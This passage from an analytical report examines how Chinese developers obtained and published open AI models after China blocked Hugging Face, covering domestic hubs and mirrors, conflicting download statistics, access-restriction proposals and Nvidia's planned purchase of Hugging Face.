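Their reluctance is easy to understand, because whoever owns a hub can see which models are gaining users, decide what appears first in search results, and make its own cloud service the easiest place to run a model. Alibaba sells cloud computing and develops the Qwen models, which compete with those of the companies it wanted as contributors. About a fifth of the models on ModelScope in March 2026 derived from Qwen, compared with about a twentieth on Hugging Face that August. That difference would worry a rival, though it may simply reflect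 Qwen's popularity in China.

Chinese companies seem to have become less reluctant to publish on ModelScope, which belongs to their competitor Alibaba. Guancha writes that by 2026 a Chinese company releasing a model would almost certainly put it there. Once a hub has millions of users, a company loses more by staying away than by helping a competitor, and it can avoid depending on Alibaba alone by also publishing elsewhere.

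Gitee, the Chinese code-sharing site, was a potentially more neutral alternative with over 10 million users at the end of 2022, but it was not yet an important place for models. L-Squared's search there for "Llama" found about 200 results, compared with more than 9,000 on Hugging Face. Gitee was also not independent, because Baidu owned 51.54 percent of its parent company, OSChina.

In 2023 OSChina used a 775 million yuan funding round to buy back control, and Baidu's stake fell to 14.04 percent, according to TMTPost's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？*. OSChina has since opened a model platform, Moli Fangzhou, and adapts models to run on Chinese-made chips. It reports more than 14 million developers on Gitee and, for 2025, a profit of about 22 million yuan on revenue of 246 million.

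Most of this comes from OSChina itself, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and was speaking just after news broke that Nvidia was buying Hugging Face. It therefore had a strong incentive to present independence as its main advantage. The change in ownership is real, but it is not clear that neutrality has won OSChina a leading position in models. The Gitee figures cover all kinds of software, and ModelScope grew quickly under Alibaba's ownership.

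### Choosing between a mirror and a domestic hub

Few alternatives match the coverage of a working mirror, which can offer nearly every public model on Hugging Face, including obscure research models that nobody has copied to a Chinese site. This advantage mostly disappears for well-known Chinese models. MindNLP lets users choose between a mirror and several domestic sources, including ModelScope and Gitee, but according to its documentation, no single source has everything.

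ModelScope is probably the more dependable of the two for large files. A large company backs it, and Madduri notes that it sends files directly, without the redirects that complicate a mirror's work. But hubdl fetches small files from ModelScope over a single connection, because splitting them sometimes produces "not found" errors. No systematic comparison of speeds exists, and padeoe's log shows that the mirror could be fast too.

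The legal differences are less clear. Someone using a mirror connects normally, without a VPN, which should avoid the rules on cross-border lines. The mirror's operator faces more risk, because the authorities could order the site to close or add its domain name to the firewall's lists. Using a mirror or a domestic hub does not exempt a company that runs a public chatbot from the 2024 security standard's requirement to use a filed foundation model. A domestic hub may help with training data, since a dataset from an accessible Chinese site is easier to defend than a dataset relayed from a blocked American site.

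Mirrors and domestic hubs differ most in control over content. Alibaba has to obey Chinese regulators, who can order it to delete a model or dataset from ModelScope. A mirror that only relays requests does not filter content, so it can supply material that a domestic hub would have to remove. However, the home page of hf-mirror.com lists only models and datasets, not Spaces. There is no evidence that padeoe left Spaces out because of the generative AI rules.

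The mirror has nevertheless operated openly for years, with a link to its operator's GitHub account at the bottom of the page. The authorities either tolerate it or have not thought it worth blocking. Both possibilities fit Jeffrey Ding's view that developers were not the target of the block.

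## Chinese open weights abroad and new disputes over access, 2024 to 2026

When the firewall cut off Hugging Face in September 2023, Chinese developers mainly lost a source of foreign models. The site also hosted Chinese models, but fewer people built on them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked the new derivative models that appeared on Hugging Face each month, which are made by further training or otherwise adapting a published model. The share derived from Chinese models rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026. By then, Chinese laboratories had become the leading suppliers of open language models on Hugging Face, which was blocked in mainland China.

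### Publishing on two hubs

Chinese companies upload the same weights to Hugging Face for users abroad and to ModelScope for users at home, a practice known as dual release. In mid-2026, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open model for programming tasks. A programmer in Seoul can load a model like this directly from Hugging Face, but one in Shanghai needs a VPN, a mirror or a copy on a domestic hub.

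A Chinese company's staff still have to reach the blocked site to upload anything, and large companies evidently managed this. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review that Baidu went from no releases on the hub in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and that ByteDance and Tencent each published eight to nine times as many as before.

Giving the weights away brings in little money directly. Companies earn more from paid access to models they host themselves, from cloud services and from hardware, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's summer report. All of these depend on developers adopting the model first, and permissive licences help. Of 178 Chinese models from 2026 with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 percent carried an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model and sell the result. Among American models of that size,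 29 percent carried one of these licences, 41 percent had custom terms, and the rest declared no licence.

### Measuring China's share of downloads

Three sets of figures show more downloads from Hugging Face for Chinese models than for American ones, but the Chinese share of the total ranges from 17 to 56 percent.

The lowest figure comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which used Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Automated programs fetch the same files repeatedly, so the study counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Its main comparisons cover only models less than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anybody uses. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese ones had 17.1 percent of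 downloads and American ones 15.8 percent.

Hugging Face's spring review put China's share at 41 percent over the past year but did not explain the calculation. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, a summary of the review, gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5 percent.

Most of the gap between 17 and 41 percent probably comes from models not assigned to any country. Longpre and colleagues attribute 57.6 percent of recent downloads to unaffiliated users and international or online groups. Without these, their figures become about 40 percent for China and 37 percent for the United States, almost the same as Hugging Face's. The match could be a coincidence, since the periods overlap by only about half a year. But Hugging Face's review also attributes 39 percent of all downloads to independent developers. Added to its 41 percent for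 China and 36.5 percent for the United States, that exceeds 100 percent, so the three can be shares of the same total only if many of those developers were also counted under a country.

Lambert and Brand have the highest figure because they counted a different set of models. They tracked about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT and excluded image generators and the small models that sort or search text. They also counted every request for a model's files as a download. From November 2023 to March 2026, the Chinese models were downloaded 1.15 billion times, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. The Chinese models took the lead in late July 2025.

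| Source | What it counts | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All kinds of recent model, one download per user per day | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads, method not given | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, every request | November 2023 to March 2026 | about 56% | about 35% |

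Some Chinese reports wrongly describe the 41 percent as a share of the models on Hugging Face. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙) correctly calls it a share of downloads. The two shares can differ widely, because about half the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6 percent of all downloads. If 41 percent of the models were Chinese, the site would have more than 800,000 Chinese models.

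Downloads are also a poor guide to how many people use a model. In the first seven months of 2026, programs and people downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing sentences, 1.55 billion times, while Alibaba's whole Qwen family had 2.045 billion downloads. Much of Qwen's total comes from its small models. In February 2026, six of them had about as many downloads as the combined output of six competing organisations, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral.

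### Downloads that Hugging Face does not see

None of these figures includes ModelScope, where many Chinese users get their models, and ModelScope's traffic can't be worked out from Alibaba's own totals. Fortune (2026) reported that Qwen models had 3 billion downloads worldwide in six months. *China Daily*, in an article republished as CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), gave the same figure as a cumulative total across all platforms. Subtracting Hugging Face downloads from Fortune's figure leaves roughly a billion downloads on other platforms in 2026, but this estimate is invalid if the 3 billion includes earlier years, as *China Daily*'s account implies.

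Mirrors may hide further downloads, since a mirror that serves a stored copy would not add to Hugging Face's count, though one that passes every request on to Hugging Face should. Counting one download per user per day might also count many people using the same mirror as one user, depending on how Hugging Face identifies them. Lambert and Brand mention a similar gap for companies that download a model once and run it internally for years.

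These omissions probably make Chinese models look less popular than they are, because the missing users are mostly in China, where people favour Chinese models. They do not make the models look less popular abroad.

### How much of the use is foreign

These statistics group models by their developer's country, wherever the users are. Hugging Face found that models are typically used most in the region where they were made, so some of China's 41 percent, and some of the derivatives, must come from Chinese users who got past the block.

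The South Korean data do not have this problem. Of 1,845 models that accounts based in South Korea published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3 percent were built on Chinese models and 35.9 percent on American ones. In 2023 the Chinese share was 1.2 percent. Ma (2026) reported these figures in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in them. However, the figures come from a South Korean think tank, Rockbridge Network Korea.

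Scientists outside China have been slower to adopt Chinese open models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for language models that researchers had used, not just mentioned. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single family of models, an estimated 37.1 percent of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2 percent of those with no visible link to China. For other open models, the estimates were 15.0 percent with a Chinese institution and 18.5 percent with no visible link, so researchers at Chinese institutions were still using foreign open models nearly as often as researchers elsewhere almost three years after the block.

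Judging by counts of derivatives, one company accounts for much of the rise abroad. Qwen alone made up 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026, practically the whole Chinese share. February was probably a high month, since Lambert and Brand put Qwen's usual share from May 2025 onwards at 40 percent or more. They identify derivatives by a label naming the parent model, count only those with more than five downloads, and exclude copies merely converted to run on personal computers.

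Hugging Face instead counts the accumulated total. In March 2026 it found 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 counting every model tagged "Qwen". Its summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, listed 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 added each day, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. By the fall report, the Qwen total had passed 170,000. Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000 is therefore not comparable with these.

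American companies also build on Chinese models. According to 腾讯科技, most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that came out of the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Many of the adaptations were modest, such as compressing a model or converting it to run well on a particular chip, so they do not show that American laboratories could no longer train large models themselves.

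### Kevin Xu's forecast

In November 2023, Xu predicted that Chinese generative AI would trail the best American technology by two to four years "for a long time, if not forever". Xu gave three reasons. First, the block on Hugging Face cut developers off from foreign datasets. Second, people on the Chinese internet write in puns and distortions to evade censors, which makes their text harder for models to learn from. Third, regulation delayed releases. Xu had heard that registering a model took two to three months, long enough to miss two or three product cycles. Xu deliberately left out American chip restrictions and argued that China's own policies would be enough to keep the country behind.

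The forecast was wrong about the size of the gap. According to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), Hugging Face's fall report found that leading open models reached scores similar to those of the best closed models two to five months later. This compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but most of the top open models by popularity were Chinese. In one test of web page design, GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens (word fragments), compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.

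Test scores can overstate a model's ability, and they exclude any stronger system that a company has not released. But for Xu to be right about the size of the gap, the scores would have to understate the American lead by at least 19 months. Xu was right that China would still be behind. The prediction also covered consumer and business applications, for which there is no comparable measure of the gap.

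Of Xu's three reasons, the block was a weak one because mirrors, domestic hubs and VPNs kept foreign models and datasets within reach. Regulation may have mattered less than Xu expected because the Interim Measures do not clearly require a company to register before it uploads weights to a foreign hub, although registration can delay a public chatbot in China. Learning from censored text may be difficult, but Chinese laboratories still built competitive models.

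### Why Chinese models spread

The strongest case for an outside cause concerns American chip controls. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, argue that models anyone can run and adapt locally become more valuable when advanced chips are scarce and access to foreign systems is uncertain. They tracked how often developers forked language-model projects on GitHub, meaning they copied the projects to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and 0.012 for American ones, and the difference was largest around the chip controls. Chinese research also shifted towards running models with less computing power after the controls of October 2022.

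Jin and colleagues present this as an association, which is harder to interpret because the United States tightened its chip controls again in 2023, the same year that China blocked Hugging Face. Developers who turned to open projects on GitHub that autumn could have been reacting to either the controls or the block. The controls cannot have directly helped Chinese companies train better models, and at most gave them a reason to economise and share.

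Company strategy fits the timing better. Lambert and Brand call Alibaba's release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024 a pivotal moment. That December, DeepSeek V3 put Chinese open models ahead of American ones in a public ranking for the first time, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*, Baidu and MiniMax had preferred to keep their models closed but began publishing them after R1's success, and leading companies came to see openness as a long-term strategy. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop that followed, in which low prices and open weights brought in users whose work improved the models and attracted more users. Meanwhile, the share of new derivative models based on Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent in February 2026.

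China's 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, encouraged open-source communities well before the surge of 2024 and 2025. American policy also encouraged them before the chip controls tightened. Chinese government backing may have made openness safer for companies and helped pay for research, but it does not explain the timing of the surge. Approved VPN lines do not explain the timing either, only how laboratories could keep downloading from Hugging Face, and later publish there, despite the block.

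The block came a year before Qwen 2.5, and its effect is hard to find in these figures. Lambert and Brand's series begins in November 2023, so it has no data from before the block for comparison. Longpre and colleagues have earlier data on which models people downloaded, but not on whether Chinese users had trouble getting them.

### Proposals to limit access

By the summer of 2026, both governments faced proposals to restrict the flow of Chinese models abroad. Reuters reported in July that China's Ministry of Commerce had held talks about limiting foreign access to the country's top models. Such a limit would have to apply before a company published its weights, because people abroad could keep and share copies they already had, as the usual licences allow. It would also be hard to reconcile with Xi Jinping's speech at the opening of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, in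 which he called on China and the world to "encourage open-source development".

Chinese companies kept publishing models after the talks became public. In August Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, the fastest rise the site had recorded. The release is only weak evidence about what the ministry will decide, because a model of 27 billion parameters is small beside Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion. A rule aimed at the top models could block successors to Kimi K3 without affecting Qwen3.8-27B.

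In the United States, the proposals were to restrict Chinese models, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, objected. He had a commercial reason, because Chinese models are a large part of the site's appeal. But a ban would also be difficult in practice, because it would affect the many American models built on Chinese ones, and somebody would have to decide how much further training makes a model American. As an American company, Hugging Face would have to obey an order to remove Chinese models, and their developers would then lose their main outlet abroad. No such removal had happened by the end of November, when Chinese models still dominated the site's popularity rankings.

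### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion, as Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B* reported. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders, and up to $1 billion would be used to retain employees. Nvidia promised that the site would stay open source and keep working with competing cloud companies.

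By late October, the US Justice Department was asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The questions were part of a wider inquiry that began under the Biden administration. Officials were also examining whether Nvidia offered more chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (2026).

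方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, noted on 29 October that the US Justice Department had announced neither a challenge nor a "second request", the formal demand for documents that prolongs a merger review. Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and in early December 2026 the deal was still awaiting approval.

In China, the news strengthened calls for hubs that no large technology company controls. Guancha complained in the headline of its article on ModelScope's growth that China was winning in models while the United States still held the "shelf". OSChina used the news to promote its own independence.

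Some of this concern predates the sale, since Hugging Face was already an American company subject to American law. That remains true under Nvidia, a California company, but the owner's commercial interests have changed. Nvidia publishes its own Nemotron models, which compete with Qwen and DeepSeek, and it sells chips that compete with the Chinese chips some laboratories now support. It could favour its own products on the site, much as Alibaba could on ModelScope. But popular Chinese models give people abroad a reason to buy Nvidia's chips, so driving those models away would hurt its main business.

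An independent Chinese hub would protect developers from decisions by Nvidia or the US government, but it would be subject to Chinese regulation, including any export limits set by the Ministry of Commerce. Its operators would also have to persuade foreign developers to leave the much larger site that their software uses by default.
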